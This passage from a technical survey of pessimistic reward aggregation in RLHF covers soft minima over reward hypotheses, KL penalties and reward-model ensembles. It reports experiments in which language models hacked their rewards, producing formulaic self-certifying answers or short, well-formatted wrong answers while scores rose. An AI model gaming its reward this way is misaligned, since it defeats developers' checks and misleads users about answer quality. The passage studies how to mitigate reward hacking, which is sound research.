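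*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects more broadly that a policy penalty limits how far the agent can follow a faulty proxy without correcting the proxy itself. It argues that the penalty should therefore be a last resort, after correcting the reward. It also notes that some recent large training runs, with rewards computed by fixed rules, succeeded without a KL penalty.

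An experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports this view. With an ordinary reward model, a KL penalty greatly improved the trained policy. After further training made the reward model pessimistic about unfamiliar responses, the policy did better without the penalty, which had been excluding good responses.

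## Penalizing beliefs and policies together

A policy penalty limits how far an agent can follow a faulty reward. A belief penalty limits how far an adversary can exploit disagreement about the reward. An agent can use both at once by solving

max over π, min over q of [ Σ q_i v_i(π) + θ KL(q||p) − β KL(π||π0) ].

As before, v_i(π) = Σ_y π(y) r_i(y) is the return under hypothesis R_i, where π(y) is the probability of a response or complete course of action y.

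### Two best responses

For a fixed policy, the last term does not involve q, so the adversary's best choice is the tilted belief. For a fixed belief q, the agent faces a single reward, the average Σ q_i r_i(y), and its best choice is the KL-regularized policy for that reward. At the solution both conditions hold:

q*_i ∝ p_i exp(−v_i(π*)/θ),

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(Σ q*_i r_i(y) / β).

The agent therefore behaves like a KL-regularized agent whose reward is the average over the hypotheses under the tilted belief instead of the prior. The objective is strictly concave in π and strictly convex in q, so only one pair (π, q) has each as the best response to the other, and the order of maximizing over π and minimizing over q does not matter. Game theorists call a pair of mutual exponential responses a quantal response equilibrium, and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the special case in which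 entropy replaces both KL terms.

In the running example, suppose the agent can randomize among Bold, Hedge and Idle, and let π0 be uniform. The table shows the solution for several settings.

| θ | β | Bold | Hedge | Idle | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 80% | 20% | 1% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 28% | 68% | 4% | 0.14 |
| Limit at 0 | 1 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 1 |
| 10 | Limit at 0 | 14% | 86% | 0% | 0.11 |
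| 10 | Infinite | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.14 |

Adding belief pessimism at θ = 10 lowers Bold's share from 80 to 28 per cent. That is still twice the 14 per cent in the best mixture without a policy penalty, because the reference policy follows Bold a third of the time and the policy penalty discourages departures from it. The penalty is therefore conservative only if the reference policy is conservative.

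The row where θ goes to 0 gives a hard worst case over the reward functions. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a problem of this kind with an entropy bonus for the policy. The bonus encourages exploration and also removes ties like the earlier one between Bold and Hedge, so with any positive β, the worst-case belief is enough to determine the right mixture.

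The protections from the two penalties add up. Suppose the right probabilities over the hypotheses are some q, not p, and that every hypothesis also overrates response y by the same amount Δ(y), where the average of exp(Δ/β) under π0 is at most 1. The belief penalty covers the wrong prior and the policy penalty covers the shared error, so

expected true return ≥ V_θ(π) − β KL(π||π0) − θ KL(q||p).

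At θ = 10 and β = 1, the first two terms come to 5.85 at the solution. If the true probabilities were 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C, the divergence would be 0.14 nats and the expected true return would be at least 4.46. Neither penalty alone would protect against both errors.

### An earlier planner with both penalties

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, had already combined a KL penalty on the policy with one on beliefs. In their problem, the reward is known, but the agent is unsure how its actions change the state of the world. They interpret the policy penalty as a limit on how much computation the agent can use to improve on its habitual behaviour.

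The planner works backwards through the states. For each state and action, it takes the soft minimum of the action's value over the possible dynamics. It then takes the soft maximum of these over the actions, weighted by the habitual policy. Every pass over the states multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor, so the method always converges. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, 66 passes bring the error below 0.01.

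The adversary in this planner picks a separate belief for every state and action, so the method is closer to the per-response value than to the multiplier criterion for a single fixed reward. Using separate beliefs distorts the planner's problem less than it would distort ours, because in its model the outcome on one uncertain grid tile gives no information about the next tile, whereas a single reward function applies everywhere.

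The planner's test environment was a grid with a goal worth +1, holes worth −1, and some tiles that push the agent in an unknown direction. The belief penalty was 1/400, which is nearly a hard worst case, and the policy penalty was 1/3 or 1/11. Both pessimistic agents avoided the uncertain tiles. The agent with the lower policy penalty (1/11) took the shortest safe route, a narrow corridor between holes. The other agent behaved more randomly, so it took a longer, wider corridor where a random step would not land it in a hole. A policy penalty can thus make some routes more dangerous, and a planner that looks ahead will account for this.

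In another experiment, the agent updated its beliefs over 300 steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that the belief penalty has no effect in the long run, because enough data removes the uncertainty about the dynamics, while a fixed policy penalty keeps the agent below the best possible performance. Lowering the policy penalty as the agent learns would avoid this.

### Why simple alternation can fail

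Alternating between computing the best policy for the current belief and the worst belief for that policy does not always solve the combined problem. In the running example, the agent starts from the prior and follows Bold 80 per cent of the time. The adversary responds by raising the probability of C to 0.37, and the agent cuts Bold to 0.1 per cent. The adversary then has little reason to favour C and lowers its probability to 0.07, so the agent returns to Bold at 68 per cent. The process ends in a permanent cycle, with Bold's share alternating between about 67 per cent and under 1 per cent.

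The solution still exists, at 28 per cent, but each round overshoots it. Close to the solution, an error of one percentage point in Bold's share becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the other direction. Higher penalties make both players less sensitive to each other. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that alternation converges in a game with one entropy penalty for both players if the penalty exceeds half the norm of the payoff matrix. The same argument with separate penalties requires θβ to exceed a quarter of the squared norm, or about 144 in the example. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since alternation already converges at θ = 10 and β = 3, where θβ is 30.

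At lower penalties, damping makes the process converge. If the agent moves only halfway to its best response each round, Bold's share goes from 80 per cent to 40, 27 and 29 per cent, and then settles at 28 per cent.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a damped method called magnetic mirror descent. With u(y) for the current average reward of y and η for the step size, the agent's update is

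π_new(y) ∝ [ π(y) π0(y)^(βη) exp(η u(y)) ]^(1/(1+βη)).

This is a geometric average of the current policy and the best response, with weight βη/(1+βη) on the best response. The adversary updates its belief in the same way. Sokota and colleagues prove that the pair approaches the solution exponentially fast if the steps are small enough. Their bound on the step size is very conservative. With both penalties at 1 and rewards as large as 20, the weight on the best response can be at most about 1 in 400. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that the final policy also converges in games with many states and a penalty towards a reference policy.

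Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, use a similar adversary to train one agent on many tasks. The adversary, subject to a KL penalty, gradually shifts practice towards the tasks on which the agent is furthest from a target return. They give three reasons for not training only on the worst task. The worst task keeps changing, progress on one task does not ensure progress on others, and the estimated return is noisy for a task that the agent rarely practises. The first two reasons also apply to reward hypotheses, but the third does not, because a designer can score every trajectory under all of them. In the experiments, a rival method abruptly dropped tasks once the agent had solved them, which caused performance on those tasks to collapse, and the agent had to relearn them.

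Corrado and colleagues prove convergence for returns averaged over all of training. A policy that cycled forever could satisfy this guarantee, so a designer who intends to deploy the last policy needs a guarantee for that policy, like the one for magnetic mirror descent.

### The entropic policy gradient

A large model cannot jump to its best response anyway, since it learns through many small changes to its parameters. To train it on the multiplier criterion, one needs the gradient of V_θ. Differentiating the closed form gives

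∇V_θ(π) = Σ q*_i ∇v_i(π),

where q* is the tilted belief for the current policy. Javed and colleagues derive this formula in the appendix that applies the soft minimum to reward hypotheses. The belief changes along with the policy, but, as with a small change in θ, this has no first-order effect.

Training therefore requires few changes to an ordinary policy-gradient method. The agent collects a batch of trajectories, and the designer scores each one under every hypothesis. The designer averages the scores for each hypothesis to estimate v_i, then uses these estimates to compute the tilted belief. The agent takes a policy-gradient step on the reward averaged under that belief. With N hypotheses, the designer computes N rewards per trajectory but needs no additional trajectories. To solve the combined problem, the agent also subtracts the gradient of β KL(π||π0) from the policy gradient.

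If the agent in the example starts from the uniform policy, the weights on A, B and C are 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14, and the averaged rewards are 5.1 for Bold, 6.0 for Hedge and 3 for Idle, so the first step favours Hedge most. Small steps also provide damping, which alternation lacks.

Javed and colleagues mix the mean with the soft minimum, so their weight on hypothesis i is λp_i + (1 − λ)q*_i for some λ between 0 and 1. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, this gave results similar to CVaR's. The test used a belief penalty of 1,000, so it provides little information about training with a low penalty.

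A low penalty also magnifies sampling noise. If the estimate of v_C has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 5, the error inflates exp(−v_C/θ) by 13 per cent on average at θ = 10. At θ = 1, it inflates it by an average factor of about 270,000, and the tilted belief mostly reflects which hypothesis's batch gave too low an estimate by chance.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) follows the same pattern with a different adversary. Its algorithm solves exactly for the worst reward given the current policy, then takes a gradient step on the policy. The convergence result guarantees only an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring almost no improvement. The entropic gradient has the same limitation when the policy is a neural network, because the objective is then no longer concave in the parameters.

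### An effective reward for each response

Hahami and colleagues avoid the game between policy and belief altogether. They train the language model on the per-response effective reward,

r̃(y) = −θ log Σ p_i exp(−r_i(y)/θ),

with the usual policy penalty. The optimal policy is proportional to π0(y) exp(r̃(y)/β). Because r̃ does not depend on the policy, there is nothing to alternate and nothing to oscillate. The rest of the training code can stay as it is.

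At θ = 10 and β = 1, with each policy in the example standing for one response, the effective rewards are 2.91 for Bold, 6.33 for Hedge and 3 for Idle. The agent chooses Bold 3 per cent of the time, Hedge 94 per cent and Idle 3 per cent. In the version with a single belief, it chose Bold 28 per cent of the time.

The difference comes from how the adversary treats Bold. When it must choose one belief for a policy that mostly follows Hedge, it raises C only to 0.14, and Bold's average reward under that belief is 5.07. When it can choose a belief for Bold alone, it raises C to 0.49, and Bold's value falls to 2.91. The per-response version therefore gives a rarely used response the same low value it would have if the agent always used it. This makes sense if a single bad response can do serious damage, but it is too harsh if only the total over many responses matters.

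### Three rules for combining reward models

Developers who train several reward models on the same data have to combine their scores. Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three rules for doing this: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the effective reward when each model has equal prior probability.

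r̃ approaches the mean score as θ grows and the lowest score as θ approaches zero. If m of the K models share the lowest score, r̃ exceeds that score by about θ log(K/m) when θ is low. The variance rule is the two-term formula with λ = 1/(2θ), so it treats the scores as Gaussian.

Suppose five reward models score a response 6, 5, 5, 4 and 0. The mean is 4, the lowest score is 0 and the sample variance is 5.5.

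| θ | Effective reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −1.50 |

The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on θ and partly on what the designer assumes about the distribution of scores. According to Hahami and colleagues, the mean should suffice when θ is high, and the minimum suits a designer who thinks the reward could be wrong in any direction by any amount. The minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members make the same mistakes. Hahami and colleagues take the practical success of the variance rule as evidence that scores within real ensembles are roughly symmetric with one peak. This inference is weak because developers usually tune λ, which can compensate for a mismatch between the assumed distribution and the actual scores in shape or width.

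None of the rules helps if the models' disagreement does not correlate with their errors. A single ordinary reward model gives no measure of uncertainty. Besides ensembles, Hahami and colleagues suggest a Bayesian final layer, which produces a Gaussian distribution of rewards from one model. They also suggest training on how confident people were in each comparison. The standard method gives a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference the same label, which makes the uncertainty estimates less reliable.

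### Estimates from five models

Even a well-calibrated ensemble is a small sample from the distribution the designer wants. The designer can put the K scores directly into the formula for r̃, or compute their mean and variance and use the two-term rule.

The direct estimate can be biased upward by a large amount. When θ is large, the estimate omits about 1/K of the correct deduction, or a fifth with five models. The missing share tends to grow as θ falls, because the deduction then depends on low scores that a small sample probably does not contain.

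A larger sample reduces the bias only slowly. In *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) simulated an insurer who sets a premium by applying the same formula to losses. At strong risk aversion, the premium was clearly too low even with 500 observed losses. The usual remedy, resampling the data to estimate the bias, also fell short because resampling cannot produce extreme losses that the data lack. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution with a component for the tail, then use samples drawn from it to estimate and correct the bias. Five scores are far too few to fit a tail, but a designer might pool the disagreements across thousands of responses to learn their typical shape, if that shape is similar from one response to another.

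The two-term rule is unbiased for Gaussian scores but very noisy. With K models, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is √(2/(K−1)), so reducing it to 10 per cent would take 201 models.

Optimization makes this noise worse. Suppose the scores for every response are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, and θ = 2, so the correct deduction is always 1. With five models, one response in twenty receives a deduction below 0.18 because its five scores happen to be close together. Training on the effective reward favours those responses. Sadana and colleagues call the general problem the optimizer's curse, meaning that the option with the best estimate is likely to be one whose estimate is too good.

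### Optimism from the same uncertainty

A standard way to derive KL-regularized policies from probability theory leads to the opposite attitude. Hahami and colleagues define an event, "success", whose probability given a reward r is exp(r/β), after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. One starts from π0, supposes that the response succeeded, and asks which response it probably was. With a known reward, Bayes' rule gives the ordinary KL-regularized policy. With an uncertain reward, it gives the same kind of policy for the effective reward

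β log Σ p_i exp(r_i(y)/β),

which is never below the mean. Uncertainty now raises the value of a response.

This happens because supposing that a response succeeded changes beliefs about the reward as well as about the response. The hypotheses that rate the response highly become more likely. In the example at β = 1, Bold has an effective reward of 9.57 and the agent follows it 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an agent that uses the mean. Bold's return of −20 under C hardly affects this, and a return of −2,000 would give the same result.

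Optimism of this kind is useful for an agent that can learn from its mistakes. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses it in an algorithm called K-learning. The agent tries uncertain actions more often, sees the real rewards, and becomes less uncertain. O'Donoghue proves that the reward the agent loses while learning grows at most with the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) gives an example in which the optimistic value makes the agent choose an uncertain option more often and so learn what it is worth.

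A language model trained on a fixed set of reward models, by contrast, never receives the true reward, so trying a response whose reward is uncertain does not make the reward any clearer. Optimism could make sense if developers regularly collected new human comparisons on the model's latest responses and no single bad response did much harm. Otherwise, it rewards the model for producing responses that the reward models score too highly.

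### One coefficient for both penalties

Hahami and colleagues set θ equal to β. They say that the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal, and that they tie them for simplicity. At θ = β = 1, their method gives Hedge 86 per cent and Idle 14 per cent in the example. (With a single belief for the whole policy, the figures are 71 and 29, because mixing in some of Idle is then a useful hedge.)

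Setting θ = β does simplify the formulas. Under hypothesis R_i alone, the agent would multiply the reference probability of y by exp(r_i(y)/β) and rescale. With θ = β, the pessimistic agent uses the harmonic mean of these factors over the hypotheses, an agent with the mean reward uses their geometric mean, and the optimistic agent uses their arithmetic mean. Both coefficients are also in units of reward per nat, but that is no reason to prefer θ = β to θ = 5β.

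Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, note that economists have used the same trade-off between utility and entropy for decision makers with limited resources and for those who doubt their models. They treat the coefficient as a multiplier chosen afterwards to satisfy a constraint. A limit on how far the policy may move and a limit on how wrong the prior may be are separate constraints, so the two penalties generally have different multipliers despite their similarity.

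K-learning does provide a derived reason for setting the two coefficients equal. Its policy is KL-regularized with a uniform reference, and O'Donoghue's analysis makes the policy's coefficient equal to the one that controls optimism. The designer can choose the shared value to minimize the bound on lost reward, or lower it on a schedule as the agent learns. The argument for equal coefficients depends on exploration and does not carry over to a pessimistic agent that receives no feedback.

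A better argument for linking the coefficients is that the two penalties can partly substitute for each other. For Gaussian rewards with mean μ and variance σ², the tied policy is proportional to

π0(y) exp(μ/β − σ²/(2β²)).

Halving β doubles the effect of the mean but quadruples the effect of the variance. The penalty on uncertain responses therefore grows relative to their mean reward just when a weaker policy penalty lets the policy move further from familiar responses. With a high β, the policy stays near familiar responses, where the reward models are more reliable, so it needs less pessimism. This is a reason for θ to rise with β, though it does not show that the two should be equal.

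A designer who has lost confidence in the reward models may want to raise β, to keep the model closer to π0, and lower θ, to take disagreement more seriously, but cannot do both with a single coefficient.

The example shows what this costs.

| θ = β | Bold | Hedge | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| 1 | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When θ and β are set to the same value, a high value keeps the agent close to the uniform reference, and a low value makes it so pessimistic that it picks Idle. No shared value gives Hedge much more than 86 per cent, whereas setting θ = 10 and β = 0.5 gives it more than 99 per cent.

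Hahami and colleagues mention the more general choice θ = cβ, where the constant c reflects how much pessimism the designer wants relative to the policy penalty. They acknowledge that fixing λ at 1/(2β) makes calibration essential, because the designer can no longer adjust λ to correct for errors in the estimated variance. For example, if an ensemble estimates the standard deviation at half its true value, the variance rule deducts the correct amount only if c is one quarter.

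## What experiments show

Few experiments test the soft minimum over reward hypotheses directly. Hahami and colleagues support the per-response version with derivations and numerical illustrations. Javed and colleagues trained agents with the per-hypothesis version in 2021, but only as a side experiment in their work on CVaR. Most of the evidence concerns related rules, such as taking the lowest score in an ensemble or subtracting a multiple of the variance. The soft minimum approximates each of these rules at suitable values of θ, so results for them are relevant to it but don't establish how it performs at other values.

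### Robots with uncertain rewards

PG-BROIL, by Javed and colleagues, extends BROIL to continuous movement and unknown dynamics. It keeps BROIL's weighted average of the mean return and CVaR, with weight λ on the mean, so a lower λ means more caution.

Three tasks use a hand-written prior over rewards. In the first, a cart on a track earns b times its position, where b is equally likely to be any of seven values from −1 to 0.2. The left side has the higher average reward, but only the centre is safe under every hypothesis. In the second, a navigation task, a robot can take a shortcut through a grey region. Entering the region is worth 50 with probability 0.4, 40 with probability 0.3, nothing with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with probability 0.05 each, for an average of +5. In the third, a two-jointed arm reaches for a goal near a region that probably gives a bonus but may give a penalty.

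Lowering λ made the agents more cautious in all three tasks. The navigating robot drove straight through the grey region at high λ, partly avoided it at 0.45, and almost entirely avoided it at low values. More caution generally lowered the mean return and raised CVaR. But the policy trained at λ = 0 did worse on both measures than the one trained at 0.2, which Javed and colleagues attribute to unstable training when the objective includes only the tail.

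In other tasks, the rewards are inferred from a few preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot learns from only three comparisons that it should collect trash in a white area and avoid the area's grey border. In a second version of the arm task, the demonstrations never enter the uncertain region, so they provide no information about its value. The most useful baseline is Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior in the same way but optimizes the mean reward under it. The table also includes preference-based RL, which optimizes the single best-fitting reward.

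| Measure | Best-fitting reward | Mean reward | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: trash collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arm: steps at target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Arm: steps in uncertain region | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In TrashBot, the mean reward gave staying in the white area about as much weight as collecting trash, because the preferred demonstrations included both. Many of the sampled hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, so the cautious agent could not do well by just staying there. In a boxing video game, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while none of the five other methods averaged more than 1.7.

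These are large gains, but Javed and colleagues report the TrashBot and boxing results at the best λ they found, and they used only three random seeds for the arm and for boxing. The arm's time at the target varied so much between episodes that the difference between 94.5 and 102.0 means little. In a separate TrashBot comparison, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the border, so its near-perfect avoidance in the table may not be typical.

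Javed and colleagues then replaced CVaR with the soft minimum for the cart, the navigation task and TrashBot. The results were similar, but in the navigation task the robot crossed the edge of the grey region at λ = 0 and 0.2, whereas with CVaR it had avoided the region completely. In TrashBot, the best λ was 0.7 instead of 0.8.

This similarity is weak evidence about the soft minimum itself, because the values of θ were extreme. For the cart, θ was 1,000. An episode in which the cart's positions add up to −200 has a mean return of 80, a lowest return of −40, and a soft minimum of about 77, so the agent was maximizing something very close to the mean. In TrashBot, θ was 1 and the posterior consisted of 20 sampled reward functions. With equal weights, the soft minimum is at most 3 units above the lowest return, in a task where returns can differ by tens of units. CVaR over the worst 5 per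 cent of 20 samples is exactly the lowest return, so the soft minimum and CVaR nearly coincided. Javed and colleagues varied λ but kept θ fixed in each task, so they did not test intermediate values of θ.

### Ensembles of reward models

In early experiments on language models, Coste and colleagues and *Helping or Herding?* both found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking compared with a single model. *Helping or Herding?* also found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before they learn from human comparisons than when only this last stage of training varies. Even in the better ensembles, all members shared some errors, which a language model could exploit.

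Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared several rules for selecting solutions based on the same scores. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. Five evaluators scored every solution, and each rule selected one solution per problem. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems.

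| Rule | Correct solutions selected |
|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 9 |
| Mean score | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 |

The differences between the mean and the other rules are well within chance. Afrin and Shihab found that averaging five evaluators did 2.8 percentage points better than using one, averaged over all possible single evaluators. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty overstated the quality of the selected solutions more than the mean did. The mean and the minimum are the two limits of the soft minimum with equal weights, so these results give no sign that tuning θ would have gained much. But the test had little power to detect a gain, because only about 3 per cent of the small model's solutions were correct.

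Barla and colleagues obtained better results with a method that takes a minimum over policies trained on separate parts of the data. It consistently improved on ordinary DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and also did well at 34 billion. The method also changes the training objective, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the minimum.

Performance depended noticeably on the number of policies in the ensemble. When the score is the minimum over the ensemble, this number partly sets the degree of pessimism, because adding a member can lower the minimum but never raise it. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend, on theoretical grounds, the smallest ensemble that still guarantees pessimism. A soft minimum with a fixed θ would let a designer choose the ensemble size and the degree of pessimism separately. The soft minimum settles at a fixed value as the ensemble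 grows, provided the distribution's lower tail is light enough, so adding members could improve the estimate without making the agent ever more cautious.

### Errors that every evaluator shares

Afrin and Shihab's theory explains why disagreement is an unreliable guide to error. Suppose J evaluators have no constant offsets, each has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their mean score then has variance

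σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

and the average variance between their scores for the same response is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

These two quantities always add up to σ², so the more of the error the evaluators share, the less of it appears as disagreement. The next table shows this for four evaluators with σ² = 1. The last column is half the disagreement, which is the amount the two-term version of the soft minimum deducts at θ = 1.

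| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the mean becomes much less reliable while the deduction falls by a factor of ten. Lowering θ makes every deduction larger, but the deductions still shrink as the mean becomes less reliable.

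No other rule can correct it from the scores alone. If true quality were higher by h and every evaluator's error were lower by h, where h is any function of the response that averages zero, all the scores would stay the same. No one can tell from the scores which description is true, so two designers with identical ensembles and scores could face very different risks.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the trained policy's reward and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. This requires the models' errors to cancel. If each model's error has variance σ² and the correlation between errors stays at ρ, the error variance of the mean never falls below ρσ², however many models a designer adds. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four real evaluators reduced the error variance only about as much as averaging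 1.5 independent ones would.

Measuring the part of the error that all evaluators share requires an outside measure of quality. If that measure is another model's score, the noise in it looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to measure the evaluators' errors against two outside measures. If the noise in the two measures is independent, it cancels out of the covariance between the two sets of errors. Finding two suitable measures may be difficult. Two held-out evaluators from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Exact answers were available for GSM8K, but 80 problems were still too few to give a useful bound on the error. Afrin and Shihab estimate that about 100,000 would be needed.

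Shared errors matter even more when a model trains against the ensemble. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked whether the solution's answer was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that it must be correct.

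Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

Averaging the evaluators' log-probabilities amounts to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, whereas a soft minimum at θ = 1 amounts to taking the harmonic mean. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.31 and the harmonic mean is 0.04. A soft minimum would have much more heavily penalized a pattern that one evaluator still rejected. It might have delayed the collapse, but it would have offered no protection once all four evaluators accepted the pattern.

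A small amount of outside evidence worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly.

### Weights from labelled examples

Researchers can also use labelled answers to decide how much weight to give each evaluator. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) used four language models to score candidate solutions to GSM8K problems. Each model's score was the average log-probability it gave to the tokens of a solution. The researchers fitted the models' weights on 200 problems with known answers and tested them on 1,119 others. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over different numbers of candidates. The best-of-N column gives the best result from selecting by one model's score or by the unweighted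 sum of the scores.

| Model writing the solutions | One random solution | Equal weights | Best-of-N | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Fitted weights clearly outperformed equal weights for the three weaker models but made no difference for the strongest. Most of the improvement came from giving more weight to the more reliable evaluator. For example, when Qwen2 wrote the solutions, Phi-3.5 received a weight of 35.0 and Qwen3 received 1.9.

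In the multiplier criterion, this information belongs in the prior p. A designer who gives every reward model the same prior probability and then tunes θ is adjusting caution, but the larger problem may be that some models are much better than others. In this experiment, 200 labelled problems were enough to correct the weights.

Some fitted weights were negative. When Qwen2 wrote the solutions, Gemma-3's weight was −9.4, so a solution counted as worse if Gemma-3 assigned it a higher likelihood. The multiplier criterion cannot reproduce this because the adversary's probabilities are never negative. A higher score from any evaluator can only raise the soft minimum. A designer who finds that a reward model is systematically wrong therefore has to reverse its scores or remove it before applying the criterion.

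### Scores for different goals

Developers also combine scores that measure different goals, such as accuracy and brevity. All of these goals matter at once, so the scores are not rival hypotheses about one reward. A soft minimum over the scores makes the agent behave as if any one of the goals might be the only one that matters.

This can still be useful when one goal is much easier than the others. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics with the sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model was learning to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

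A soft minimum with a low enough θ could have opposed this change. If the format and length rewards were equal at each step, and all three rewards had equal prior weights, then at θ = 0.25 the soft minimum of the average rewards falls from 0.43 to 0.35, while their mean rises from 0.48 to 0.66. By step 40, the adversary puts 94 per cent of its weight on accuracy. When θ is above about 0.41, the soft minimum rises too.

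Yuan and colleagues tested a different rule with a similar effect. During training, it raises the weight of any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving. Across three sets of mathematics problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 55.9 per cent accuracy before training, 37.5 per cent after training with fixed weights, and 60.7 per cent with the adaptive rule. Correct formatting was less frequent with the adaptive rule, at 70.2 per cent compared with 94.4 per cent for fixed weights. The adaptive rule is the better choice if accuracy matters most, which is for the designer to decide.

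In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot two equally weighted scores, one for safety and one for progress on the task. The robot sampled up to 75 short sequences of actions, predicted the result of each in a second simulator, and executed the one with the highest total score. The researchers introduced errors into the second simulator, either by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

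With an accurate simulator, choosing among 75 candidates instead of taking one at random raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 49.8 per cent and cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3 to 4.5 per cent. The gains were smaller with the faulty simulators, where these figures averaged 47.0 and 9.1 per cent. In some groups of tasks, considering more candidates made results worse. When the robot worked near people and the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75.

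Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies. One samples a candidate with probability that rises exponentially with its score. Wang and colleagues explain that this approximates the KL-regularized policy, so it tests a penalty on the policy rather than on beliefs. The table shows the results with 75 candidates, using a good setting for each type of error.

| Simulator error | Safe completion: highest score | Safe completion: random choice | Violations: highest score | Violations: random choice |
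|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The improvements are modest, and Khattar and colleagues found no single setting that was best for every error and both measures.

The other remedy fits the weights of the two scores, as Wang and colleagues proposed. It helped slightly when the arm responded too strongly. When the arm responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent and violations rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per cent. When positions were noisy, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because the noise made the predicted safety score nearly useless. Safe completion rose slightly, but so did violations. Fitting weights to average performance can therefore remove a safety score, whereas a soft minimum with a positive prior on safety would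 always keep some weight on it.

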